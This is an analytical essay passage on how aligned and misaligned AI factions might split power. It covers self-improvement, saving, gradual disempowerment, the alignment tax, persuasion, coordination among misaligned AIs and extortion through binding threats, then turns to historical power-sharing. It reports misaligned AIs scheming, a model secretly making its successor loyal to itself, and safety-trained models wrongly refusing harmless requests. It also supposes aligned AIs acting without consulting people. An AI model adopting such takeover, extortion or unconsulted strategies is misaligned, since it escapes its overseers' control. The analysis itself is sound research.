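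It therefore matters whether AI is already speeding up its own development, and the reports from leading developers conflict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

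By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress as of October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

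Both of Google's accounts could be true. AI can do a lot of the work without making progress much faster, because the work it can't do limits the pace. If agents instantly did 46 percent of all research work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be less than twice as fast. The actual effect is probably smaller, since OpenAI's 46 percent covers only tasks of a certain length that staff chose to give to agents. But the possible speedup grows quickly as the remaining work shrinks. Research could be up to ten times as fast with 90 percent automated, and up to a hundred times as fast with 99 percent.

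Faster research doesn't necessarily widen leads either. If every developer's research became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would shrink to about 12 days, and the trailing developer would be no worse off in relative terms. The lead widens only if the leading developer speeds up more, for example because it keeps its best AI for its own researchers.

### Claiming resources in space

A faction could also increase its share by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected most of the rest would have a far larger economy than everyone on Earth combined. This route doesn't require growth to speed up with size, and it could work even if rivals had copied all the leader's technology.

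Davidson is unsure how claims to the solar system's resources would turn out. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim 60 percent of them, leaving the shares unchanged. Or it might claim more than 90 percent because it got there first. Other countries would have a strong reason to prevent this, since it would leave them at the leader's mercy, although the leader might credibly promise to respect their independence.

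Even if factions divided resources exactly in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a faction briefly has 90 percent of output because its technology is ahead. Once technology approaches its physical limits, the leader stops improving and the others catch up. If the factions divide the solar system at the leader's peak, the leader gets 90 percent and keeps it even after the others catch up. If they divide it later, the leader may get only half.

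An aligned faction that is behind but catching up should therefore try to delay any division of space, and one that expects to fall behind should try to settle it early. Christiano points out that a delay of a few decades loses almost none of the reachable stars, which supports waiting if only the total matters, but those decades could greatly change who gets the stars.

### Saving and spending

Factions may also grow at different speeds because one saves more. Christiano considers a misaligned AI that has 1 percent of the world's resources and invests all of them in long-run influence, while people invest only a tenth of the other 99 percent. The AI then accounts for about 9 percent of total investment (1 unit out of 10.9). He treats this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might be able to take back by taxing savers.

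Whether the AI's advantage is one-time depends on how much people spend as they get richer. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year, the AI starts with 1 percent of it and reinvests all its income, and people start by spending nine-tenths of theirs and investing the rest. If people keep spending the same amount each year, they invest a growing share of their income, and the AI's share of capital levels off at about 9 percent, as in Christiano's calculation. If they always spend nine-tenths of their income, their capital grows by only 1 percent a year while the AI's grows by 10 percent. The AI then has as much capital as they do after about 54 years, and 99 percent of the total after about 108. If capital earned 100 percent a year, the AI would catch up in less than eight years.

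Trammell and Patel expect persistent savers to pull ever further ahead once machines can do all the work. In the past this process limited itself, because extra machines are worth little without people to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Heirs also tended to squander large fortunes eventually, whereas an AI might be able to commit itself never to do so.

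*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) discusses their claims that wages will shrink to nothing as a share of income and that a global tax on capital is nearly the only way to limit inequality. Albrecht objects that the argument mixes several issues, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. The dispute over wages matters less for AI factions, because each can make its own workers. Their shares depend on how much of their income they reinvest, and how.

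Trammell and Patel add that long-run growth depends on how much risk an investor takes. Suppose a bet has a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, an investor stakes 20 percent of their wealth each time. A faction with linear returns might stake everything, because that gives the highest average result. After ten such bets, it would have a 0.6 percent chance of being about a thousand times richer and would otherwise have nothing. A misaligned faction with linear returns could therefore have a very large expected share but would probably ruin itself.

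A tax could cancel the saver's advantage. If people always invest a tenth of their income, a 90 percent tax on the AI's investment income would cut its growth to 1 percent a year, the same as theirs. Another option is to require everyone to spend some minimum amount. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, but a 5 percent requirement would hardly slow a faction whose capital doubled annually.

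Owners can also avoid a tax by moving their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country and capital earns 5 percent a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel expect that some capital could eventually operate in international waters or in space, outside any government's reach. Christiano's remedy would therefore work best early, while the majority can still find the misaligned faction's assets and force it to pay.

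### Losing influence without a conflict

People could lose influence even if AIs never tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people. About 60 percent of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do.

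If AI replaced people in all these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them. Companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to companies that moved faster by letting AI decide. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies could become like states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. In the milder version, people become richer but have less and less say in what happens. In the more extreme version, they struggle to afford land, energy and food in an economy that mostly serves AIs.

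Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would correct each other. They argue that if governments taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion, so people's loss of influence in one place could cause them to lose it elsewhere.

The argument relies mostly on plausible incentives, and oil states are only a loose comparison. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that societies could deliberately keep power widely shared after human work loses its value.

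In a mixed population, gradual disempowerment would mainly threaten the aligned faction. Suppose half the world's AIs follow instructions from companies and governments, and competition pushes those institutions to use four-fifths of their resources for purposes that people wouldn't choose. People then direct only a tenth of the world's resources, even though no AI in their half has disobeyed anyone.

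An AI that acted on human values more broadly could warn people about this, refuse instructions that made it worse, or coordinate with other aligned AIs to stop it. It would still face competition from misaligned AIs that consulted nobody. If consulting people lowered the aligned faction's annual growth rate by one percentage point, as in the example of safety precautions, the faction would lose more than half its share in a century. It could keep its share if it stopped consulting people, but they would then have to trust it to use that share well.

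## Advantages that depend on what a faction values

An aligned faction grows more slowly if it stops to consult people, and its values can hold it back in other ways too. A misaligned rival with equal resources may save more, have nobody to protect and care little whether a failed gamble ruins the Earth. The aligned faction can't simply copy its rival, because it would have to give up some of what it wants influence for. Most differences in values favour misaligned AIs, but several have a counterpart that favours aligned ones.

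### The cost of building aligned AI

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by testing a model's reasoning before and after safety training. Early results were discouraging. *Safety Tax* (2025) reported that one set of safety training data cut a 32-billion-parameter model's average reasoning accuracy by 7 percent. Another set made the model safer but cut its accuracy by 31 percent.

Newer safety training methods reduce capability much less. A training step that makes a model safer can also make it worse at maths. When the two aims conflict, the method in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. The average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on tests of maths, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, while its safety score rose from 44 to 93. A model twice that size went from 73.4 to 73.8, whereas some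 other methods lowered its score by up to 9 points. However, the smaller model wrongly refused 22 percent of harmless requests, up from under 5 percent, even after extra training meant to prevent this.

Alignment can also start earlier in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made invented documents about well-behaved AIs about 1 percent of a model's training data. In test scenarios, the model then chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time instead of 45 percent. Its average capability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

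The tax may keep falling as AIs take over the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving the models' abilities. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the size of the tax depends on how researchers train and test a model, and that nobody should assume a loss is unavoidable.

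The next table uses the earlier contest formula to show how much a given tax would affect an aligned faction with half of all resources.

| How much less effective alignment makes its resources | Chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 | If decisiveness is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 49% |
| 4% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% |
| 30% | 41% | 26% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because a point on a reasoning test isn't the same as a percentage point of effectiveness in a war. The experiments trained models to refuse requests or choose good answers, which a model could do without having good long-run goals. Aligning the goals of an AI smarter than its developers could reduce its performance far more than this training did.

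Some alignment work makes up for its cost, since people prefer to use an assistant that does what they ask. A majority could also require every developer to do the same safety work, so that nobody gained by skipping it, but this would help only against developers the majority could find.

### Keeping people alive

Unlike people, AIs don't need clean air, food or a narrow range of temperatures, so a misaligned faction could start a pandemic or poison the atmosphere without hurting itself. Human enemies usually want the places they conquer to stay habitable, so past wars are a poor guide to how much destruction such a faction would accept.

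Protecting people also uses up resources. If each side has 50 units and the aligned faction uses 10 on vaccines, filtered air and shelters, its chance of winning falls to 44 percent if decisiveness is 1, and to 34 percent if it is 3. The amount needed depends on the number of people, not the size of the faction, so an aligned faction with only 10 units would have nothing left to fight with.

Machines are also fragile, because data centres need constant power and cooling, their chips come from a few factories, and people maintain all of it. Until robots can run the whole supply chain, a misaligned faction that killed everyone would soon lose its own hardware. After that, people would be the more vulnerable side.

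A majority can reduce the danger by controlling the materials for making pathogens and by building shelters early. But laws cannot make people as hardy as machines, and no one has a good measurement of how large this disadvantage would be.

### Changing people's minds

An aligned faction answers to people, so a rival could gain control of its resources by persuading those people. A misaligned AI that answers to nobody doesn't have this weakness.

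Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. Extra training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27 percent. The same methods tended to make the models less accurate, which suggests an honest AI would be at some disadvantage. But the models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and an honest AI can do that too. Changing someone's opinion on a political issue is also much easier than getting them to hand over a company or an army.

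Models are also vulnerable to persuasion. When another AI kept rewording harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter model responded safely 49 percent of the time before Sun and colleagues trained it and 100 percent of the time afterwards. Developers can retrain a model against each attack they discover, which they can't do with people, though a new kind of attack might still work.

An aligned AI could screen the messages people receive, and a majority could ban AI systems from political persuasion. Screening gives the AI a lot of power over what people believe, so it makes sense only if people already have good reason to trust the AI. That trust could itself be an advantage, because people might willingly give an aligned AI information, labour and political support that a misaligned one could get only by hiding its aims.

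### Recklessness

The game described earlier shows how a reckless side can win without a fight, because the more careful side surrenders. The two sides take turns, starting with the careful one. Either side can press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying both sides. If neither presses it, each side has an even chance of winning. Both value their own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. The careful side values its rival's victory at 2, but the reckless side values the careful side's victory at 0.

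If the careful side waits, its rival will press the button, because pressing gives the rival 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, more than the 1.5 it expects if neither side presses. Waiting is then worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the careful side. Pressing first is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so the careful side surrenders.

It does so only because it considers its rival's victory more than 60 percent as good as its own. An aligned faction wouldn't think that about an AI that planned to turn everything into paperclips, so in this game it would press the button first. Its caution is more of a handicap against a rival that would let people live fairly well.

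A faction can be reckless with resources too. Suppose two factions each own half of one galaxy and race for a second, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each spends half of what it has and gets half of the second galaxy. If one cares only about expanding, it spends everything. The other then does best by spending 41 percent of what it has, and gets 29 percent of the second galaxy. This assumes that extra spending always helps, but it might make little difference if probes that use few resources can already travel at close to the speed of light.

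The two factions can't negotiate an end to this race, because one of them doesn't mind the waste. A majority could forbid launching probes without permission or building AIs with such goals, but enforcing that would take very intrusive surveillance. More capable AIs aren't necessarily more reckless, though. In OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permissions, the newer and more capable model did much better than its predecessor.

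### Scruples about means

An aligned AI may refuse to lie, steal or attack a rival that has done nothing wrong. It might also pass up options like the misaligned ones in Tice and colleagues' scenarios, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, which they designed to be useful for many different goals. In one scenario, a model designing its own successor can secretly make it loyal to the model's values instead of the developers'. A model that takes such options 9 percent of the time instead of 45 gives up most of its chances to gain influence.

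Scruples are less of a disadvantage when the law holds everyone to them. If a majority reliably punishes fraud and theft, those willing to commit them gain little. Enforcement works less well against crimes that nobody detects, or against a faction strong enough to ignore the courts.

Honesty also helps a faction make deals, since an AI that doubts a promise demands a larger share. An honest faction could give up less for the same deal, provided its rivals can tell that its honesty is real.

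### Coordination

Christiano expects AIs with explicit goals to coordinate more easily, and this could matter more than any of the disadvantages above. Suppose ten factions each have a tenth of the resources, and one of them is aligned. If all ten fight separately, the aligned faction has a 10 percent chance of winning. If the other nine fight as a bloc, the aligned faction's chance is still 10 percent when decisiveness is 1, but only 1.2 percent when decisiveness is 2.

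Misaligned AIs may not trust each other enough to form that bloc. Their goals can conflict with each other as much as with human values, and each has to worry about what the others will do once the aligned faction is gone. People could exploit this distrust by rewarding any AI that exposes a plot. If each of nine conspirators independently had a 10 percent chance of accepting the reward, the chance that at least one accepted would be 61 percent. It would be lower for nine copies of the same model, because their decisions would be much less independent.

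In the experiments described earlier, more than a thousand OpenAI agents worked together, but much smaller groups often failed to agree on a number. A majority could restrict private communication between AIs and limit how many copies of one model do sensitive work. These rules would be hard to enforce if AIs also did most of the enforcing.

### When a threat is credible

Threats could distort the split the most. In Christiano's example, 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 percent have no equivalent threat, because they would lose almost everything by carrying one out.

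*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simpler case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob thinks she is more than 10 percent likely to follow through, he expects to lose less by paying.

But if Bob refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing. Her threat is credible only if she has another reason to press it, such as wanting a reputation for carrying out threats or hating Bob, or if she has given control of the button to a machine she can't stop.

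AIs may be especially good at binding themselves in this way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. The same technology might let an AI prove that it would carry out a threat.

A small faction risks little by threatening to destroy everything. In the next table, a faction has bound itself to destroy the world unless it gets half, and everyone has linear returns. The last column shows how sure the others must be that the threat is real before they do better by giving in.

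| Threatening faction's share | Lowest chance of payment that makes the threat worthwhile | How sure the others must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 44% |
| 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 40% | 80% | 17% |

A faction that holds 1 percent of resources gains on average even if its threat works only one time in 40. The other factions should refuse unless they think the threat has at least about a 50 percent chance of being real. But if the value they get grows with the square root of their resources, they should give in once they think that chance is 29 percent.

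Human values also make a faction unusually easy to threaten. People care about suffering, so others can threaten them with outcomes much worse than nothing, whereas a universe can't contain fewer than zero paperclips. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat many animals. Forethought adds that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats themselves. They could then lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

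### Refusing to pay

If everyone knows that a faction never gives in to threats, nobody can profit by threatening it. Suppose Alice is certain to press the button if Bob refuses. Her threat is worth making only if he would give in more than a third of the time, so he can deter her without being completely firm. The majority in Christiano's example does need to be completely firm, because even a 2 percent chance that it will give in makes the threat worthwhile.

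This policy can still end in disaster. A threatener might commit to carrying out its threat before it learns that the target won't give in, or might not believe that the target will refuse. The target may also consist of many groups, and if one secretly gives in, threateners have a reason to try again. If the target's leaders answer to voters, a threatener can hope that frightened voters will overrule them.

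The target also has to decide what counts as a threat. Forethought points out that if Alice threatens Bob, he will probably consider the world worse than if she had never existed, whether or not he gives in. A fair trade doesn't have this effect. By that test, much of the bargaining done under the threat of war would count as extortion, and a faction that refused all of it would often end up fighting.

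A majority could outlaw threats, as most legal systems already outlaw blackmail and threats of violence. But *Convergence and Compromise* notes in a footnote that existing laws don't rule out every threat to destroy something of value, which suggests that the line may be very hard to draw objectively. It also expresses doubt that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last.

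Force is more promising against a faction with 1 percent of the resources, as long as the majority acts before the faction has a weapon that could destroy the world. Inspectors can probably find the weapon if it takes a huge arsenal, but they have to watch everyone if one small laboratory is enough.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann's 2018 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an AI an extra, meaningless goal that would attract threats. For example, an AI that serves people could also be made to hate a particular kind of metal ball. An extortionist would then threaten to make these balls rather than to hurt people, and carrying out the threat would do no harm.

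The new target must be at least as attractive to the extortionist as the old one. If the AI would give in to 30 percent of threats against people, it should also give in to about 30 percent of threats involving metal balls. The extortionist will keep threatening people if the AI gives in less often than that, while giving in more often makes extortion more profitable, so the AI will face more of it.

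Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, notes that this balance is hard to achieve because each side will be quite unsure about the other. An AI that gives in to 35 percent of metal-ball threats, just to be safe, encourages extortion. A separate problem is convincing the extortionist that the AI really cares about metal balls.

Even a perfect surrogate goal wouldn't protect the faction's share. If an AI would have given up half the world to keep people from harm, then with the surrogate goal it would give up half the world to stop metal balls from being made. The surrogate reduces the damage only when the AI refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat.

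### The damage when someone carries out a threat

That damage could be much larger than the resources involved. *Convergence and Compromise* considers a future in which 1 percent of all resources go to carrying out threats in the worst possible way. If good and bad things count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 without the threats. If bad things count 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

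| How much bad things count relative to good | Value if 1% of resources go to carrying out threats | Percentage of resources that would cancel out all the good |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 98 | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 89 | 9.1% |
| 100 times as much | −1 | 0.99% |

Bad things could count for more than good things, either on moral grounds or because some kinds of suffering take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. On some other views, there is a limit to how good the future can be, and good things can't compensate for bad ones at all.

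A faction that holds one of these views has the strongest reason to give in to threats, so it is also the most tempting target. A rival with 1 percent of the resources could create the suffering on its own territory, without a weapon that could destroy the world. A peaceful division that gave each faction complete control over its own part would therefore also let each one make this kind of threat, unless the factions kept a right to inspect each other.

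## How rival groups have divided power in the past

Political parties, rebel armies and empires have had to divide power with rivals, and the results range from nearly proportional shares to one side taking everything. The best evidence for proportionality comes from coalition governments, in which several parties share the cabinet, usually because none has a majority in parliament. Researchers can count both the seats each party brings and the ministries it gets.

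### Ministries in coalition governments

In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that members of a coalition expect rewards in proportion to the resources they contribute. Political scientists now call this Gamson's law. *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies* (Browne and Franklin, 1973) tested it on 324 cases of a party joining a government in 13 countries. On average, the smallest parties' share of the ministries was about 1 percentage point higher than their share of the coalition's seats, and the largest parties' share was about 6 points lower.

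Later studies found a bigger bonus for small parties. Warwick and Druckman (2006) estimated that a party gets about 7 percent of the ministries plus 0.79 percent for each percent of the coalition's seats it holds. A party with a tenth of the seats would then get 15 percent of the ministries, and a partner with the other nine-tenths would get 78 percent. These add up to only 93 percent, but the shares must total 100. Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, avoided this problem by comparing the ratios between parties' shares, using data on 910 parties in 308 governments. For two-party coalitions, their average result has the same form as the contest formula described earlier, with an exponent of 0.71.

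| Smaller party's share of the coalition's seats | Its share of ministries, 2006 estimate | Its share of ministries, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 17% |
| 25% | 27% | 31% |
| 40% | 39% | 43% |

The relationship between seats and ministries also varied a lot between governments, even within one country. The spread Martin and Vanberg found implies that a partner with a tenth of the seats could easily get from 11 to 27 percent of the ministries.

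In 1989 the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn published a bargaining model whose predictions are quite different from Gamson's law. A randomly chosen party proposes a division, which takes effect if a majority accepts it. Otherwise the parties draw again for a proposer. Suppose three parties have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the seats, so that any two have a majority, and each is equally likely to make the next proposal. If delay doesn't reduce the value of the ministries, each party expects a third of them from another round, so a partner will accept a third now. The proposer keeps two-thirds and the remaining party gets nothing. Under Gamson's law, a coalition of the two largest parties would divide the ministries 53 to 47.

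The party that forms the government is usually large, and large parties tend to get less than their proportional share, so comparisons based on seats don't support Baron and Ferejohn's model. The model does better when researchers measure parties by bargaining weight instead. In the example, all three parties have the same weight because each needs exactly one partner. Some studies that use this measure find a bonus for the party that forms the government. Schofield and Laver (1985), in *Bargaining Theory and Portfolio Payoffs in European Coalition Governments 1945-1983*, found that Gamson's law predicted best in five of twelve countries, and that these five tended to have few parties. In countries with many parties, a theory based on members' threats to leave for another coalition worked better.

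One explanation for Gamson's law is that parties aren't single actors. Any group of legislators who could bring down the government has to get something, so a party with more legislators needs more posts. This explanation wouldn't apply to a bloc of identical AIs that always acted together. The bloc's leverage would depend mostly on whether the others could govern without it, as in Baron and Ferejohn's model.

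Gamson's law also applies only to parties in the government. If the parties with 35 and 25 percent of the seats form a coalition, they divide the ministries roughly 58 to 42, and the largest party gets none. Browne and Franklin left opposition parties out of their 324 cases, along with two parties that had supported a government during a crisis without taking any ministries. Predicting which parties will form the government is much harder than predicting how they will divide the ministries. Gamson's own theory about which coalition would form had about a 2 percent chance of picking the right one.

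For a small aligned faction, getting into the winning coalition could therefore matter more than the share it negotiates there. Suppose it has a tenth of the power and joins one large partner in a coalition with 60 percent. It provides a sixth of the coalition's power, and at the average Martin and Vanberg found, it would get about 24 percent of the rewards. It would average more than its proportional tenth if it got into such coalitions more than about 41 percent of the time. A party left out of a coalition keeps its seats and can try again after the next election, but an AI faction might not get another chance.

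### How civil wars end

Coalition partners bargain under a constitution they expect to outlast the government. The two sides in a civil war can't rely on one, and they agree to divide power much less often. Kreutz (2015), in *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, examined 357 occasions between 1946 and 2012 when fighting between a government and rebels stopped.

| How the fighting ended | Number of cases | Share of cases | Still at peace ten years later |
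|---|---|---|---|
| Military victory | 124 | 35% | 61% |
| Peace agreement | 42 | 12% | 48% |
| Ceasefire | 45 | 13% | 47% |
| No clear outcome | 146 | 41% | 31% |

Victories were almost three times as common as peace agreements, but the most common outcome was neither a victory nor an agreement. In many of these cases, fighting fell to fewer than 25 deaths a year while both sides kept their forces and aims.

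The last column compares very different wars, so it doesn't show that victory is the best way to get a lasting peace. On average, victories came after about six months of fighting and peace agreements after almost five years. Only nine victories came in wars that had lasted five years or more. Many of the short wars were coup attempts or similar crises. A country that has fought for five years has more dead, more refugees and better-organised armies, so its peace would probably be more fragile however the war ended.

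Civil wars have ended in victory less often since the Cold War. Howard and Stark (2018), in *How Civil Wars End*, calculated that victories made up about 55 percent of endings from 1946 to 1989, 18 percent from 1990 to 2001, and 22 percent from 2002 to 2013. Settlements, in which they include ceasefires, made up 38 percent in the second period and 32 percent in the third. They attribute much of the change to outside powers. During the Cold War, the superpowers generally accepted wars being fought until one side won. Afterwards, the United States and its allies pressed for negotiations, even when this brought their opponents into government.

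More recent figures suggest that both kinds of decisive ending, victories and peace agreements, have become rare. Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2025* reports that victories fell from 49 percent of endings in the 1970s to 9 percent in the 2010s, and peace agreements fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of Endless Wars* reports that the share of conflicts that faded out rose from about 20 percent to nearly 70 percent over the same decades.

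If outsiders caused most of these changes, the record is a poor guide to a world in which AI factions hold nearly all the power, because no outsider would be strong enough to push them towards a settlement. A frozen conflict would also be less stable between factions that grew at different speeds, since the faster one could wait to resume fighting until it was sure to win.

Wars between countries are more likely than civil wars to end in a deal. *Civil War Termination* (2013) cites an often-repeated estimate that two-thirds of wars between countries end in negotiated settlements, while two-thirds of civil wars end in victory. A likely reason is that two countries can make peace and keep their armies, while the sides in a civil war usually have to live under one government. AI factions would be more like the sides in a civil war if they shared networks and power stations, and more like two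 countries if they controlled separate star systems.

### Does sharing power make peace last?

The political scientist Barbara Walter argues that disarmament is the main obstacle to ending a civil war by agreement. Rebels who give up their weapons can no longer punish the government for breaking its promises, which is a commitment problem of the kind described earlier. Walter concludes that these wars almost never end in a settlement unless a strong third party guarantees both sides' security.

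Power-sharing might provide some of that security from within. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished four kinds of power-sharing: political (such as guaranteed posts in government), territorial (such as self-rule for a region), military (such as places in a joint army) and economic. Peace was more likely to last when an agreement included more of these kinds. One plausible reason is that a group that loses an election may still be safe if it has its own officers in the army and runs its own region.

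But 38 wars is a small sample, and researchers disagree about what counts as power-sharing. Fearon and Laitin, using a narrower definition, found only nine cases after civil wars since 1945. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because enemies who already trust each other a little may be more willing to sign detailed agreements. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied 16 agreements and found that peace lasted better when the two sides fully carried out the military terms, but some sides may have done so because peace was already going well.

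The length of the guarantee seems to matter a great deal. In *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, Johnson (2020) distinguishes permanent constitutional changes from coalitions that expire at the next election. Governments usually have an advantage in elections because they control the state's money and institutions, so rebels who expect to lose have a reason to return to war while they still have weapons. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi returned to war in 1992 after a poor result in the first round of a presidential election, although the peace process had been on schedule.

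Johnson lists 16 power-sharing settlements in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2005. Eight made constitutional changes, and in all eight the fighting between the two sides stopped within six months and did not resume for at least five years. The other eight set up only temporary arrangements, and none met that standard. One of the successes, Angola's 2002 agreement, is weaker evidence because it came after the rebel leader Savimbi had died in battle and his movement was close to defeat. But a statistical analysis of 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups around the world also supports permanent guarantees.

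Burundi's settlement gave the Tutsi a share of power larger than their share of the population. They are roughly 14 percent of the population, but they had dominated the army. The new constitution gave them 40 percent of the seats in the National Assembly, and major laws needed a two-thirds majority, so they could block those laws. Their share was much closer to what they could have gained by fighting than to what they could have won in an election.

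Other researchers doubt that dividing posts among leaders helps much. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) found that only institutions that restrain a government, such as independent courts and guarantees of civil liberties, reduced the risk of civil war. *Power Sharing* (Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, 2019) found that formal rules worked mostly by leading groups to share power in practice. If the same is true of AIs, a written agreement between AI factions would do little unless it changed who controlled computers and weapons.

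Some victors share power even though they don't have to. Kreutz found 30 cases in which defeated rebels joined the government, and peace lasted at least five years in 22 of them (73 percent). After peace agreements that brought rebels into government, it lasted that long in 18 of 24 cases (75 percent). The samples are too small to show that peace is equally stable after a victory and after an agreement.

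### Why dictators share power and take it back

Dictatorships are a closer match for AI factions in one respect, since no court can make a dictator keep a promise. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a 2023 review, Anne Meng, Jack Paine and Robert Powell argue that to share power, a ruler must give rivals more than money. They also need some means of punishing a broken promise, such as control of troops or a region. But rivals can use the same means to seize power.

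Suppose a revolt has the same odds as the war in the earlier example of shifting power and destroys the same share of the total. The rival has a 40 percent chance of winning, so a revolt would give it 36 percent of the total on average and the ruler 54 percent. The rival's chance will soon drop to zero, so it won't trust a promise of future income. If the ruler gives the rival command of enough troops to keep its chance at 40 percent permanently, the rival will accept 36 percent of the total, and the ruler can keep 64 percent rather than 54.

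Now suppose commanding those troops would raise the rival's chance to 55 percent. The rival would then demand at least 49.5 percent, leaving the ruler with at most 50.5 percent. The ruler would do better to refuse and face the revolt, which leaves 54 percent on average. A faction strong enough to threaten a ruler can therefore still fail to get a share, because any protection that would secure the share would also make the faction too dangerous.

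Rulers tend to share power when they are weak. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, a 2020 book on African regimes, Meng found that leaders who were weak when they took office were more likely to accept institutions that limited them. A weak ruler may later become stronger, which puts those who share power with him or her at risk.

Uganda's first government followed this course. At independence in 1962, Milton Obote's party had no majority, so he governed with a party loyal to the king of Buganda, the country's most powerful kingdom. The king became president in 1963. By 1964, enough legislators from other parties had joined Obote's side for him to govern alone, and he ended the alliance. In 1966 he suspended the constitution, and soldiers under Idi Amin attacked the king's palace and drove him into exile. Amin overthrew Obote in 1971.

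The king held a large share of power while Obote needed the votes of the king's party, and lost it within a few years of Obote finding other votes. Relying on force to take back a share is also dangerous, as it made Obote dependent on the officer who later removed him.

### When benefits match power

In his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, Powell argues that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power. Older theories disagree about whether war is less likely when countries are equally strong or when one is much stronger. In Powell's model, either situation can be peaceful.

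Suppose a country has 30 percent of the benefits and a 30 percent chance of winning a war for all of them, and each side would lose 5 percent of the total by fighting. War would give the country 25 percent on average and its rival 65 percent. Both already have more than that, so neither wants to fight. The result is the same if the country has half the benefits and an even chance of winning. But if its chance rises to 60 percent while it still has only 30 percent of the benefits, war would give it 55 percent on average, and it will demand a better deal. Its rival should agree if it knows the true odds, but it may underestimate the country's chance of winning and offer too little.

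A small mismatch does no harm, as long as the division stays within the bargaining range.

In *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008), Reed and colleagues tested Powell's claim and found that conflict between two countries was more likely when their shares of power and benefits were further apart. This is some of the most direct evidence that a proportional split can be peaceful, but benefits are harder to measure than power. Researchers can count soldiers and measure steel production, but they have to use rough proxies for how much a country benefits from the existing order.

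Power here means a faction's odds of winning, which can differ greatly from its share of resources. When those odds shift, the factions have to adjust how they split the benefits to match.

### The partitions of Poland

European monarchs in the 18th century often tried to keep benefits in line with power by making matching gains. When Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire around 1770, Austria feared that Russia would become too strong and considered fighting to stop it. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a plan for Russia, Austria and Prussia to each take land from Poland, which had fought none of them.

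Poland was large but badly defended. In 1717 it had limited its army to about 24,000 soldiers, no more than about a twentieth of the four countries' combined forces. In 1772 the three powers took nearly a third of its land and forced its parliament to approve the loss. Poland lost more land in 1793 and 1795. The table's figures are rough because historians' estimates vary.

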